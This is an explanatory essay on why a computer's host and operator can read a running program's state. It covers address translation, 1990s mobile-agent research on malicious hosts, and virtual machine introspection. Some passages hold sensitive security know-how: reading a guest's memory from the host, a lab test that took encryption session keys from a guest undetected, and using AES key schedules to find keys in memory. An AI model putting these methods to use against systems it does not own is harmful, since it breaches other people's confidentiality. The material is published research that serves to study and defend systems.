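# Why software has no privacy from the machine that runs it

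## Why the machine can read the program it runs

A computer program needs a processor to carry out its instructions, memory to hold its data and, usually, an operating system to share both among many programs. The machine and this system software together are the program's host, and the person or organisation that controls the host is its operator. On an ordinary computer, the host can read the program's entire internal state while it runs: its memory, the values in the processor's registers, its cryptographic keys and its current position in the code. Because the operator controls the host, the operator can read this state too.

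This hardly matters on a personal laptop, because the operator is also the program's owner, the party on whose behalf it runs and whose secrets it holds. It matters when people rent computers from each other. *On Data Banks and Privacy Homomorphisms* (Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos, 1978) describes a small loan company that keeps its records on a commercial time-sharing service, a computer that many customers use at once. The service's own systems programmers could presumably read the records. The company could encrypt everything before sending it, but then the service could do little except store it. To find the size of its average loan, the company would need some machine to work with the figures. Cloud computing customers are in much the same position. David Kaplan, a security architect at the chip maker AMD, said in a 2016 talk that they must fully trust the company that hosts them (Kaplan,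 2016, *AMD x86 Memory Encryption Technologies*).

### The layers under a program

Suppose someone uses a purchasing agent, a program that shops on its owner's behalf, to buy a bicycle. The agent can spend up to 900 euros, and the owner wants to keep that limit secret because a seller who knew it would ask for 899. The agent runs on a rented machine whose operator may well have ties to bicycle sellers.

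Several layers lie between the agent and the memory chip that stores its limit. The agent is an application that runs on an operating system. In a cloud, that operating system is usually a "guest" inside a virtual machine, one of several simulated computers that share a physical one. The hypervisor divides up the physical computer, working with the host's own operating system. Beneath this software is the firmware, code that comes with the machine and starts it up, and at the bottom are the processor and the memory chips.

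Software closer to the hardware normally has more privilege. *AMD Memory Encryption* (Kaplan, Powell and Woller, 2021) explains that in the traditional design, privileged code has full access to the resources of all less privileged code. An operating system needs this access to programs' memory so it can load them, pause them, and move their data to disk when memory runs short.

Protection therefore runs in one direction. *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, lists the requirements for memory management in KVM, the hypervisor in Linux. One is that a guest must not be able to touch host memory outside its own allotment. None keeps the host out of the guest's memory. Another is that Linux must stay in control of that memory, so that it can swap guest pages to disk, move them and merge them.

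### Where the number 900 is

Programs use virtual memory addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses using page tables. These tables match each block of virtual memory (a page, typically 4,096 bytes) to a block of physical memory. Inside a virtual machine, this translation happens twice.

Suppose the agent keeps its limit at virtual address 0x7f3a1c2b5a10, where 0x marks a hexadecimal number. (The addresses here are made up, but they fall in ranges that Linux uses.) The last three digits, a10, give the position within the page and stay the same when the address is translated. The guest's page table maps virtual page 0x7f3a1c2b5 to page 0x4d2e7 of what the guest treats as physical memory, so the limit is at guest physical address 0x4d2e7a10. Without a hypervisor, that would be its address in real memory. Here the hypervisor has another page table, which maps guest page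 0x4d2e7 to page 0x1a90c3 of real memory. The limit is therefore at host physical address 0x1a90c3a10, where the memory contains the bytes 84 03 00 00, which is how a common PC processor stores 900, with the lowest byte first.

Each layer has its own route to those four bytes.

| Layer | Where it finds the 900 | What the agent could detect |
|---|---|---|
| Guest operating system | 0xffff88804d2e7a10, in the guest kernel's map of memory | Nothing reliable |
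| Host operating system and hypervisor | 0x7f888d2e7a10, in the process that contains the virtual machine; 0xffff8881a90c3a10, in the host kernel's map of memory | At most a delay |
| Firmware | 0x1a90c3a10 | At most a delay |
| Processor | A register, whenever the agent compares a price with its limit | Nothing |
| Memory chip | The cells behind 0x1a90c3a10 | Nothing |

The long addresses beginning with ffff come from a direct mapping of all physical memory that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, maintains. *Memory Management*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists 0xffff888000000000 as the start of this mapping in the common layout. The kernel can read any physical memory cell by adding the cell's address to that starting point. (Many systems shift the starting point at random when they boot, but the kernel has the shifted value.) The guest kernel adds the address it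 treats as physical, while the host kernel adds the real physical address.

An administrator of the host can read a KVM guest's memory without any kernel programming. That memory is part of the address space of a process on the host, much like the memory of any other program. If the process places the guest's memory at 0x7f8840000000 and upward, the limit is at 0x7f888d2e7a10. The Linux manual page *process_vm_readv(2)* documents a standard call for copying data from one process to another, and an administrator with the right permissions can use it to read the limit from that address.

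Copying an agent's memory leaves the original unchanged, so the agent could detect the copying only by the time it took. KVM's developers aim to keep the guest from telling that its memory hardware is emulated "except for timing", and a hypervisor can adjust even the guest's clock. Firmware is harder still to observe. Some events on a PC trigger a system management interrupt, which halts the operating system while firmware code runs. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Hardware Latency Detector*, the kernel "does not even know" that these interrupts are occurring, and the detector works by looking for unexplained gaps in time. A gap is evidence that something ran, but it doesn't show whether that was code adjusting a fan or copying a number.

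Reading a program's memory does not necessarily require software. Ordinary memory chips hold their contents unencrypted, so, as Kaplan and his co-authors note, someone can probe the hardware, snoop on the connection between memory and processor, or carry out a cold boot attack, which recovers data left in the chips after a restart.

### The general argument

All this might look like an accident of how PCs and Linux developed. It isn't, or not mainly. A program runs as a series of steps. Write *s* for its internal state before a step, *x* for the input that arrives, and *f* for the rule by which the program goes from one state to the next. The new state is then

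*s*′ = *f*(*s*, *x*).

The host computes *f*, so it must hold *s* in a form to which it can apply *f*. An operator who can read whatever the host holds can therefore read *s*. In the agent's case, *s* contains the limit of 900 euros, *x* is a seller's price of, say, 850 euros, and the step is the comparison 850 ≤ 900. An ordinary processor needs both numbers to compare them.

Encrypting the limit with an ordinary cipher doesn't hide it from the operator if the agent makes the comparison on the host. The agent can't compare the ciphertext with 850, so it has to decrypt the limit first, and for that it needs the key. If the agent carries the key, the key is part of *s*, and the operator has both the key and the ciphertext. Encrypting the key with a second key leaves the same problem for the second key. If the owner sends the key over the network at the last moment, it becomes part of *s* on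 arrival. The owner could keep the key at home and make the comparison there, which is safe enough, but then the host no longer runs the part of the program that mattered.

In *Security for Mobile Agents*, Farmer, Guttman and Swarup wrote that a mobile agent, a program that travels between computers, cannot carry a key in a form that it can use on an untrusted machine, because "Someone will peek." Yee (1997), in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents*, likewise saw no hope of an agent keeping its keys secret from a malicious server under the standard approaches.

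The argument assumes that the operator can read everything the host holds, and that the host needs the state in plain form to compute with it. It covers only secrets that the program uses while on that host. Farmer and his co-authors point out, for example, that an agent can encrypt the data it has gathered with its owner's public key, which can't decrypt it, as long as nobody needs to examine the data before the agent returns. The agent can protect the prices it has collected this way, but not the limit, which it consults at every offer.

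An operator who holds a program's state may still not understand it. Nothing labels the bytes 84 03 00 00 as a spending limit, and a careful programmer could store the limit as two random-looking numbers that add up to 900. This slows an operator down without necessarily stopping one. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999) observed in *Mobile Agent Security*, their guide for the US standards institute NIST, that the host can monitor every instruction an agent executes, and they counted negotiation strategies among the secrets at risk. An operator who watches the price of 850 arrive can follow it to the comparison and see what it is compared with. Obfuscation tries to make such tracing infeasible by rewriting a program so that it still works but nobody can learn its inner workings from its code.

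### Two ways of escaping it

Rivest and his co-authors already had both of the main escapes in 1978, each of which denies one of the assumptions.

The first is hardware that hides the state from its operator. They sketched a computer with a second, physically secure set of registers and its own arithmetic unit. An encoder-decoder between these and the main memory would decrypt data on the way in and encrypt it on the way out. In the agent's case, the cells at 0x1a90c3a10 would then contain ciphertext, both kernels would copy ciphertext, and the readable 900 would exist only inside the secure part of the processor. Getting the customer's key into the machine was awkward. They suggested that the customer visit the manager of the service, who alone knows a system key, and have the manager encrypt the customer's key under it. The customer would then no longer have to trust the systems programmers,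 but would have to trust the manager and whoever built the hardware. The modern form of the idea is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor designed to keep a program's state from the rest of the machine.

The second escape is an encoding that the host can compute on without decoding it. If φ is the decoding function, *f* an operation on ordinary numbers and *f*′ its counterpart on encoded ones, the requirement is

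φ(*f*′(*a*, *b*)) = *f*(φ(*a*), φ(*b*)).

Computing on the encoded values and then decoding gives the same answer as decoding first and then computing. One of the paper's examples can be done by hand. The owner picks a secret base, say 17, and writes every number in it. Then 900 becomes (3, 1, 16), since 3 × 17² + 1 × 17 + 16 = 900, and 850 becomes (2, 16, 0). The host adds the digits in each position, without carrying, and gets (5, 17, 16). The owner decodes this as 5 × 289 + 17 × 17 + 16 = 1,750, which is the correct sum, and the host computed it without using the base.

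This protection is weak. Suppose the seller owns the host and recognises (2, 16, 0) as the shop's own list price of 850. The seller can then solve 2*n*² + 16*n* = 850, find that *n* is 17, and decode the limit. In the discussion printed with the paper, a participant named Rabin raised the danger of an adversary who already knows some of the data, and Rivest agreed that all the systems he had presented were probably open to variations of it.

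Even a strong encoding would leave a deeper problem, because the agent has to compare numbers. Rivest and his co-authors proved that an encoding cannot be secure if the host can both compare encoded numbers and encode numbers of its own choosing. If the agent's encoded limit is a whole number below 1,024, the host can test whether it is at least 512 (yes), 768 (yes), 896 (yes) and 960 (no), and keep halving the range until the tenth answer leaves only 900. They noted that the same restriction applies to the secure hardware.

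Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows arbitrary computation on data without decrypting it, avoids this by keeping the result of each comparison encrypted too. That works for an owner who can wait for the result, but it is less useful for an agent that must tell a seller immediately whether it will buy. *Cryptographic security for mobile code*, an IBM paper, states that if the host is to receive some output of the computation, securing the code requires at least minimal trust in a third party.

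### What an operator might do besides read

Reading the limit is a breach of confidentiality. Jansen and Karygiannis distinguish this from two other kinds of harm. A breach of integrity is an unauthorised change to the program, its data or its results. For example, the operator could write b0 04 00 00 into the cells at 0x1a90c3a10, setting the agent's limit to 1,200 euros. A breach of availability is a refusal of service, such as when the operator delays the agent or switches it off.

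A defence that protects a program's privacy, integrity or availability may not protect the other two. For example, an author's signature on an agent's code lets others detect changes to the code but does not keep it private. Jansen and Karygiannis also knew of no general way to detect malicious changes to an agent's state while it runs. Yee thought integrity was perhaps more critical than privacy. Availability is the hardest to defend from inside the machine because the operator can switch the machine off. Kaplan and his co-authors acknowledge that AMD's encryption of virtual machines does not protect a guest against denial of service.

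How much this matters depends on the operator. With a trusted operator, the owner accepts that the host can read the 900 limit and relies on nobody abusing that access. The owner's decision to trust the operator doesn't limit what the operator can do. An honest-but-curious operator runs the agent correctly but reads whatever it can. This case is easy to underrate because nothing visibly goes wrong. For example, the operator passes the limit to a seller, the seller asks 899 for a bicycle that would have cost 850, and the agent makes a valid purchase. A malicious operator also alters, replays, copies or stops the program.

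Copying duplicates a program's internal state, including any keys, to create a second instance that starts out identical to the first. Farmer and his co-authors concluded that a system of travelling agents cannot reliably tell an original from its clone. Rewinding restores a program to a saved earlier state and runs it again, perhaps on different input. This can reveal secrets even when the operator cannot read the state. Suppose the agent is sealed inside perfect hardware, but the operator can save and restore the sealed state. The operator offers the bicycle at 512 euros, sees the agent accept, restores the saved state, offers it at 768, and so on, finding the agent's limit in ten runs. The agent's memory contains only the run that the operator keeps, so it has no record of the other offers.

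### Two senses of "partly visible" code

Owners and operators often see only part of each other's code, and the phrase "partly visible" can mean either of two quite different situations.

In one, the owner can check only part of the host's code, perhaps because the hypervisor's source is public and the firmware's is not. On an ordinary machine this gives limited assurance, since any single layer under the agent is enough to copy the 900. Even if all the code were public, the owner would have a great deal to read. The Linux kernel alone had grown to almost 22 million lines by the time of AMD's 2021 paper. The owner also has to establish that the published code is the code that is running. Farmer and his co-authors saw little prospect of doing this remotely. A checking program on the host might itself have been tampered with, which leads to a regress, and test runs are unlikely to catch tampering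 designed to show only in unusual but important circumstances. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running, is meant to stop the regress, but it requires the owner to trust the hardware that signs.

In the other situation, the host can read only part of the program's code. The agent's routines for finding bicycles might be readable, while the comparison with the limit runs in protected hardware or is obfuscated. The open part may still reveal something about the hidden one. The host handles the prices that go in and the decision that comes out, and it can see whom the agent contacts. Jansen and Karygiannis give the example of an agent that communicates with a travel agent. Even if the host can't read the messages, the contact suggests that the owner will soon be away from home, and the platform's administrators could pass that on to thieves.

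## Software agents sent to competitors' servers in the 1990s

A mobile agent is a program that can pause on one computer, move over the network to another, and resume from the same point. To do this, it must carry both its code and its internal state. Systems of the 1990s differed in how much of the state they moved. Jansen and Karygiannis contrast Java applets, small programs that web browsers downloaded as code alone, with Aglets, an IBM system that also moved the values of a program's variables. Telescript, one of the languages that Farmer and colleagues describe, could move a whole running process.

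Agents were appealing because they saved time. A program that queries a distant database a hundred times waits for a hundred replies, while an agent that travels to the database waits for one round trip. In *Security in the Sanctuary System*, Hohlfeld, Ojha and Yee (2002) give the 1997 Pathfinder mission to Mars as an extreme example. A message to Earth and back took 20 to 40 minutes. In 20 minutes even the mission's slow on-board processor could carry out 24 billion instructions, so it analysed images and planned paths itself. They expected similar pressure to process data where it is on Earth, because processors keep getting faster but signals can't travel faster than light.

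A shopping agent is most useful when it visits companies that compete for its owner's money, but during each visit it runs on a host operated by the company it is visiting. Researchers called this the malicious host problem.

### A flight booked on a rival's computer

In 1996 Farmer and colleagues at the MITRE Corporation worked through an example with two airlines. A customer sends an agent, written by a travel agency, to United Airlines' server, where it looks up flights and stores the results. It moves on to American Airlines' server, looks up flights there, compares the fares and picks a flight. Then it goes to the chosen airline's server, reserves the seats and returns home. Each airline, they assumed, gives true information about its own flights because it wants the customer's business, but it has no such reason to leave its rival's fares unaltered.

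Suppose United charges 400 dollars and American charges 450. The agent arrives at American with the 400 in its memory, and American's server changes it to 500. The agent then correctly finds that 450 is lower and books American. Alternatively, the server could leave the fares as they are and move the agent's program counter, which records the next instruction to run, to the branch of the code that books American. Either way, the customer gets a valid reservation but pays 50 dollars too much.

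United can cheat too, even though the agent visits it first. If United expects American to be cheaper, its server can change the agent's instructions to reserve 100 seats instead of two. The agent then reserves 100 cheap seats at American, so American's flight appears full and later customers have to fly United.

These attacks need different remedies. The number of seats doesn't change during the trip, so the customer can sign it before the agent leaves, and a server can check the signature before it accepts the reservation. The agent picks up United's fare on the way. United could encrypt the fare with the customer's public key, which would stop American from making any useful change to it, but then the agent couldn't compare the fares at American. Farmer and his co-authors therefore advised that an agent make critical decisions like this one on a neutral, trusted host, such as the customer's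 own machine or the travel agency's, and only then go to the chosen airline to book.

Encrypting the fare would also keep American from reading United's 400 and quoting 399 for a seat it would have sold for 350.

### What they thought impossible

Farmer and his co-authors sorted the security goals for mobile agents into three groups: impossible, easy, and possible with new work. The impossible goals include most of what an agent's owner would want.

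They argued that an agent can't keep its code private, because every server on its route has to read the code to run it. The same goes for keys and any other data the agent will need on a server its owner doesn't trust. The owner could encrypt a key under a master key and give the master key to selected servers. But those servers would have to be trustworthy, and trustworthy servers can already set up encrypted connections among themselves, so the agent would gain nothing by carrying a key. They therefore expected the airline agent only to reserve seats, and the customer to pay separately in a transaction that required her to be online with her private key.

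Agents cannot exchange private messages on their own because they lack keys. If both agents are on trusted servers, the servers can encrypt the messages for them. If either agent is on an untrusted server, that server can read whatever the agent reads.

The argument about clones also depends on keys. If a server copies an agent and sends both copies onward, neither has a secret of its own, so neither can prove that it is the original. Their code and signed data must be identical because the server lacks the private keys needed to sign anything new. Only the unsigned part of their state can differ, and the server can write anything there.

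They also saw no way to make a server run an agent correctly, run it to the end, or forward it to the destination it specified. Checking the result afterwards seemed hopeless too, because an owner who already knew what the agent would compute would not have needed to send it.

Familiar techniques were enough for the easy security goals. Authors and senders can sign an agent, servers can encrypt it while it travels between them, and a server can limit what a visiting agent may do. These measures protect servers from agents and protect agents from eavesdroppers on the network, but they do little to protect an agent from the server running it.

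Of the goals that needed new work, state appraisal was the closest to the airline example. The agent's author writes a function that checks whether the agent's state makes sense, and signs it together with the code. Each server runs the function before it starts the agent. The technique was meant to catch agents that an attacker turns against their owners. In one case, an agent collects a list of running processes from a suspect computer and takes it home to a trusted one. The suspect computer swaps the two addresses in the agent's memory, resets its program counter and sends it back, and the agent then spies on the trusted computer. An appraisal function could catch a swap like that, or a couple's request for 100 seats in the airline example, but it can't catch all tampering. *A Framework to Protect Mobile Agents by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 2000) describes an agent that keeps only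 the lowest price it has found and discards the others. If a server alters the prices before the comparison, the remaining state contains no inconsistency.

### A protected computer inside the server

Yee, at the University of California, San Diego, was just as pessimistic in 1997 about agents on ordinary servers. His remedy was to change the server. The grant abstract for the Sanctuary project, on Grantome, proposes placing a secure coprocessor inside the server as a "sanctuary", which gave the project its name.

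Yee explains in *Bennet's Research Summary* that a secure coprocessor is a small computer that plugs into a larger one and comes in a package with tamper sensors. If anyone tries to probe its internal state, it resets and erases its memory. It uses the larger machine's network connection and disks but does its computing inside the package. Each device has its own public key, which the manufacturer certifies. A program's owner can encrypt the sensitive part of the program with that key, and only that device can decrypt and run it. With such a device in American's server, the airline agent could compare its fares there without American being able to read or change them.

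The customer then no longer has to trust American, but does have to trust the hardware's manufacturer, which Yee assumed would be a widely trusted third party. He had run an operating system on Citadel, a prototype of such hardware from IBM's research division, and IBM announced a commercial device, the 4758, in the summer of 1997 (Yee, 2004, *Secure Coprocessors Research*). Few servers had one, though, so agents visiting ordinary servers needed another form of protection.

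Yee proposed a way to detect tampering by those servers, which Jansen and Karygiannis describe. The agent starts with a list of secret keys. At United, it uses the first key to compute a checksum of United's fare, then erases that key before moving on. American can change United's fare from 400 to 500, but it can't compute a matching checksum without the erased key. So an agent can carry a useful key if it erases the key before reaching the server that would misuse it. The scheme fails if United keeps a copy of the key and later either helps American or receives a second visit from the agent. Only the owner can verify the checksums, so the agent may already have booked a flight based on a false fare before the tampering is discovered.

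By 2002 the Sanctuary system relied heavily on avoiding bad servers. Its agents could check certificates about a server, such as the result of a security audit, before deciding whether to go there. Hohlfeld and colleagues still assumed that an agent cannot hide keys from the server it runs on.

### Secrets with an expiry date

Fritz Hohl, at the University of Stuttgart, looked for a defence that needed no special hardware. *A Protocol to Detect Malicious Hosts Attacks by Using Reference States* (Hohl, 1999) illustrates the danger with an agent that visits flower shops, remembers the cheapest and buys there with electronic money. A host can copy the bits of an electronic coin and spend it, and the agent may notice only when it tries to pay with the same coin several stops later. The agent's code also checks whether the current shop is the cheapest so far and whether it is the last on the list.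 A host can make the agent buy immediately by treating both answers as yes. This changes only how the code runs, so someone who inspects the code afterwards will find it intact.

Hohl proposed the time-limited black box in 1998, accepting that a determined operator would eventually work out any agent. Before the agent leaves, a program obfuscates, or scrambles, its code. The agent also has an expiry date, after which it and some of its data become invalid. If an agent expires after 30 minutes and an operator needs two hours to find the electronic coin in it, the coin will be worthless by then.

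The 30-minute limit is hard to choose. The agent has to expire before any operator could succeed, so the owner needs a lower bound on the time that an attack takes. An experiment can't supply one. If a team of experts takes two hours to understand a scrambled agent, the owner learns only that two hours are enough, and someone with a better analysis tool might need five minutes. Jansen and Karygiannis knew of no technique for establishing a lower bound on the effort of reverse engineering an agent. They also knew of no way to quantify the protection interval, which they called a serious drawback. Hohl conceded in 1999 that nobody yet knew whether hard enough scrambling techniques existed, and that it was unclear whether one could compute the expiry date at all.

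The method also works better for secrets that can be cancelled. A bank can declare a coin invalid, but a seller who learns that the owner of the bicycle agent was willing to pay 900 euros may still be able to use that number if she shops there again next year.

Even if an agent were scrambled so well that nobody could ever analyse its code, an operator could still feed it different inputs and watch what it does, as in the ten offers that revealed the bicycle agent's limit. *A Protocol Preventing Blackbox Tests of Mobile Agents* offers a defence against such testing, but it depends on registries, which are services on other, trusted machines, so the agent's protection no longer comes from software on the untrusted host alone.

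### Carrying an encrypted function

Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin replied in 1998 that the arguments for impossibility contained an error. Their answer depends on a distinction, which Jansen and Karygiannis point out, between a function and the program that implements it. A host must be able to read the program it runs, but it doesn't necessarily learn the function the owner wants to compute. If the owner can encrypt the function and write a program for the encrypted version, the host can run that program and return a result that only the owner can decrypt.

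They showed how to do this for polynomials. Suppose that the owner of the bicycle agent gives each offer a secret score that depends on the length of the guarantee, *x* years:

*f*(*x*) = 2*x*² + 3*x* + 5.

The secret is in the coefficients 2, 3 and 5. The following cipher is a toy, chosen because the sums are easy to do by hand, and not one that Sander and Tschudin proposed. The owner picks a secret number, 101, and adds a different multiple of it to each coefficient:

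- 2 + 7 × 101 = 709
- 3 + 4 × 101 = 407
- 5 + 9 × 101 = 914

The agent carries the polynomial 709*x*² + 407*x* + 914. A seller offers a four-year guarantee, so the host puts in *x* = 4 and gets 709 × 16 + 407 × 4 + 914 = 13,886. At home the owner divides this by 101 and keeps the remainder. Since 13,886 = 137 × 101 + 49, the score is 49, which is also what the original polynomial gives: 32 + 12 + 5. The multiples of 101 pass through the calculation and then disappear in the division. (This works only while the true score is below 101.)

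The host doesn't need the secret number, because it only adds encrypted numbers together and multiplies them by ordinary ones. Any cipher that allows these two operations would work. The toy version is easy to break. If the seller guesses that the last coefficient is 5, subtracting it from 914 leaves 909, which has only a few factors, including the secret number, 101. A serious version needs a cipher that withstands such guesses.

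According to Hohl, in 1999 the method covered only polynomials and rational functions, which are ratios of polynomials, and nobody had implemented it. The bicycle agent's main decision, whether a price is within the limit, is awkward to express in these forms. A polynomial that equals 1 for every whole price from 0 to 900 and 0 for the prices above that must have a degree of at least 901, because subtracting 1 from it gives a polynomial that is zero at 901 different prices.

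The host also must not receive the answer in readable form. If the agent announced its scores, the seller could try guarantees of zero, one and two years, see 5, 10 and 19, and solve for all three coefficients without breaking the encryption. The agent has to take its encrypted score home, so it cannot bargain on the spot. In 2001, Algesheimer, Cachin, Camenisch and Karjoth published a protocol for agents and hosts that distrust each other. Tate and Xu note in *Mobile Agent Security Through Multi-Agent Cryptographic Protocols* (2003) that the protocol assumes access to a trusted third party.

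Sander and Tschudin also wanted agents to be able to produce digital signatures. If the encrypted function is a signing procedure with a key inside it, the agent can sign on the host without revealing the key. But a host has little need of the key if it can make the agent sign whatever it likes, and Jansen and Karygiannis warn that encrypting a function does not prevent replay or "experimental extraction".

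### Which of the impossibilities were permanent

Farmer and his co-authors were writing about hosts that belonged to competitors and ran ordinary software. They granted in a footnote that an owner who had some assurance about a host's hardware and operating system could make sure that the right program was running there. Their claim that nobody can authenticate a host's software therefore applied only where the owner lacked that assurance, and a secure coprocessor is one way to provide it.

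The argument against private code and data in agents was that a host must be able to read what it runs. This isn't true of every possible host. The operator of a secure coprocessor can't read its memory, even when the device is in the operator's own server room. A host that runs an encrypted polynomial can read every instruction without learning the coefficients. Polynomials are a small class of programs, but fully homomorphic encryption later removed that restriction. The argument that an agent can't carry a secret key fails for the same reasons. An agent that can carry a key can also exchange private messages, although the host can still see that messages are passing and where they go.

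They also went too far in saying that there is normally no way to check whether a host ran an agent faithfully. In 1998, Giovanni Vigna proposed that each host keep a trace of the run, including every input the agent received, and pass on a signed fingerprint of it. A suspicious owner can ask for the trace, run the agent again on the same inputs and compare the results, without knowing the answer beforehand. Hohl's own protocol has the next host do this check every time, which roughly doubles the work of running the agent. Neither method catches a host that lies about the inputs. Both also miss a host that only reads the agent, because reading doesn't change the agent's state.

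Other items on the list hold for any host, whatever hardware or encryption the owner uses. An operator can always refuse to run an agent or to send it on, even if the agent runs on a coprocessor that depends on the server for network access. In 2000, Hohl listed twelve areas of attack and thought that two could not be prevented: refusing to run the agent, and returning false results for its system calls, such as a request for the time.

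Clones also remain a problem, even with encryption, because a copy of an encrypted agent is identical to the original. Telling them apart requires either a record that the host doesn't control, like the trusted registries, or a device that holds a unique key. Rewinding also works even against perfect hardware, as long as the operator can read the agent's answers.

### What became of mobile agents

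In 1999 Jansen and Karygiannis thought that mobile agents were moving from the laboratory into auctions, contract negotiation and stock trading. The measures they list for protecting agents tend to detect tampering rather than prevent it, but a few simple schemes limited where agents could go. In Jumping Beans, an agent returned to a secure central host after every stop. Aglets servers accepted agents only from other servers on a list of trusted peers. Jansen and Karygiannis also suggested that designers might make agents less mobile the more sensitive their tasks were. This is sensible, but it keeps agents away from the competitors' servers they were meant to visit.

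Trusted hardware didn't catch on for this purpose either. Hohl wrote in 1999 that no commercial application created a need for it and that no manufacturer produced it. His second claim overlooks IBM's 4758, unless he meant devices made specially for agents. *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, a later survey by Oey, Warnier and Brazier, still describes protecting a migrating agent on hosts its owner doesn't control as "almost impossible". It rates trusted hardware as the most effective remedy, but usually more expensive than the alternatives.

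Security may not have been the only obstacle to mobile code, although a 1995 IBM report called it the main one, according to Farmer and colleagues. In a 2004 summary, Yee also saw no "killer app", a single use that would make people want the technology. Sanctuary was then at an early alpha stage, although its agents could run both on an ordinary workstation and inside a coprocessor card. In August 2018, NIST withdrew Jansen and Karygiannis's guide along with ten other outdated publications, noting that present-day technology is much more complex than what the guide covers.

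## An ordinary virtual machine in the cloud

Cloud customers usually rent a whole virtual machine, install an operating system in it, set the passwords and perhaps encrypt the disk. The provider may know none of the passwords, but it runs the hypervisor, and an ordinary hypervisor can read all of the virtual machine's memory.

The bicycle agent's spending limit was easy to read in the first example because we were given its address. An operator who opens the memory of a real guest with eight gigabytes sees more than eight billion bytes, with no label showing which four hold the limit.

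### From bytes to programs

In their 2003 paper *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*, Garfinkel and Rosenblum coined the term "virtual machine introspection" for inspecting a virtual machine from outside to analyse the software in it. They built a prototype, Livewire, by modifying VMware Workstation, a commercial hypervisor.

The hypervisor can first suspend the guest or save a snapshot of its entire state, so that nothing changes during the inspection. Livewire could also check a guest periodically while it ran, though its developers left open how best to read a kernel that keeps changing.

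The tool then has to interpret the raw data. A hypervisor handles memory pages, registers and disk blocks, while the operator wants to know about programs and files. This gap between the raw data and its meaning is called the semantic gap.

Livewire bridged it with knowledge of the guest's operating system. It relied on an adapted version of crash, a program engineers use to examine a Linux kernel's memory after a failure. The kernel's debugging information gives the addresses of its main variables and the layout of its records, and crash uses these to turn raw memory into a list of running processes.

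Linux keeps a record for each process, with its name and a way to find its page table, and links these records in a chain. To find the bicycle agent, a tool looks up the start of the chain and follows it to the agent's record. The tool then uses the agent's page table and the hypervisor's to find the limit, as in the first example.

The operator still has to know which virtual address to look up. Information about the Linux kernel is public, but the agent's memory layout may not be. Searching the agent's memory for the bytes 84 03 00 00 helps only if the operator already suspects that the limit is 900, and small numbers are common in any program's memory. An operator with a copy of the agent could study it beforehand, or trace it as it handles an offer.

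### Why defenders want the same access

Garfinkel and Rosenblum wanted to catch intruders. A security program inside a computer has a good view of what happens there, but an intruder who takes over the operating system can disable it or feed it false information. A program that monitors only the network is harder to attack, but it has to infer what is happening inside the computer. Introspection gives a security program a good view of the computer while making the program harder to attack.

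Livewire's "lie detector" module compared the list of processes that the guest's own tools reported with a list it rebuilt from the guest's memory. A process that appeared only in the second list was a sign that someone was hiding it.

The two researchers tested Livewire with publicly available attack programs on a Linux guest with 256 megabytes of memory. The lie detector worked well against rootkits, programs that conceal an intruder's presence. Another module blocked all the kernel backdoors in the test by preventing changes to sensitive parts of the kernel. A third searched memory for byte patterns from known malicious programs and often found these programs before anyone had run them. It found some in the memory of ssh, a program for encrypted connections, while ssh was still downloading them. After each attack, the researchers rolled the virtual machine back to a clean state.

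A guest can mislead this kind of tool. Some rootkits leave the kernel's table of system calls intact but make the kernel use a different one, so a monitor that checks the original table finds nothing wrong. An owner who distrusts the operator could also rearrange the guest's kernel to mislead the tool. That would widen the semantic gap, but the operator could still read the bytes and search them for patterns, which doesn't require knowing the kernel's layout.

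### Whether the customer would notice

In *Get Your Head Out of the Clouds*, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories tested whether a cloud provider could use introspection to get around its customers' encryption. They ran the tests on their own servers, using KVM with Windows 10 and Linux guests, so the results are not evidence that any provider does this.

The researchers first targeted the Firefox browser, which protects connections to websites with temporary keys called session keys and has an optional function for exporting them. They set breakpoints in the code that handles these keys. At a breakpoint, the guest stops and the hypervisor takes over. When Firefox was about to discard a key, their tool redirected the guest to the export function, copied the decoded key and let Firefox continue. Because Firefox's own code decoded the key, they needed to know little about how Firefox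 stores its keys.

Their second method only read memory. A system process called LSASS holds the session keys of many Windows programs. The tool searched LSASS's memory for three linked records with recognisable contents and took the keys from them.

The researchers copied the guest's encrypted network traffic at a virtual switch and used the keys to decrypt the copy. They delayed the copy slightly so that the right key would be available, while the original traffic continued undisturbed. They could also read encrypted files, because the tool copied the data when the operating system passed it to a program in readable form.

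To see whether a customer might notice a slowdown, they timed downloads and file operations, with 30 runs for each condition. The largest files gave these averages:

| Task | Without introspection | With introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Download 1 MB, taking keys from Firefox | 67.17 ms | 66.81 ms |
| Download 1 MB, taking keys from LSASS | 67.17 ms | 68.32 ms |
| Write a 100 MB encrypted file | 75.58 ms | 76.97 ms |
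| Read a 100 MB encrypted file | 653.14 ms | 660.14 ms |

The table shows downloads with only one of the two encryption methods the researchers tested. None of the differences in the file tests was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that a guest practically can't detect the eavesdropping. The data support a slightly weaker claim, because runs varied enough that the 7-millisecond difference in the last row is compatible with a slowdown of up to about 17 milliseconds, or with none. A customer who suspected introspection could also time very short operations instead of whole downloads, and Garfinkel and Rosenblum had warned that timing might reveal a monitor. Still, a customer who is just using the machine would be unlikely to notice anything.

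The Sandia researchers knew of no defence that a customer could set up alone. The provider could offer processors that encrypt a guest's memory, or use a hypervisor that keeps its own administrators out. Microsoft's Hyper-V, for example, starts before the operating system that manages it and can shield its memory from that system.

### How to recognise a key

A cryptographic key is often easier to find than a number like 900, even though a good key looks random. Programs tend to store other values they have computed from the key, and these help to locate it.

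AES, a widely used cipher, expands a 128-bit key into a "key schedule" of 44 words, each 32 bits long. The first four words, *w*₀ to *w*₃, are the key itself. Each later word follows from two earlier ones:

*w*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ₋₄ ⊕ *w*ᵢ₋₁,

except that when *i* is a multiple of four, the last word goes through a fixed scrambling step first. The symbol ⊕ stands for a bit-by-bit comparison that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, if a byte of *w*₁ is 5a and the same byte of *w*₄ is 3c, that byte of *w*₅ must be 66.

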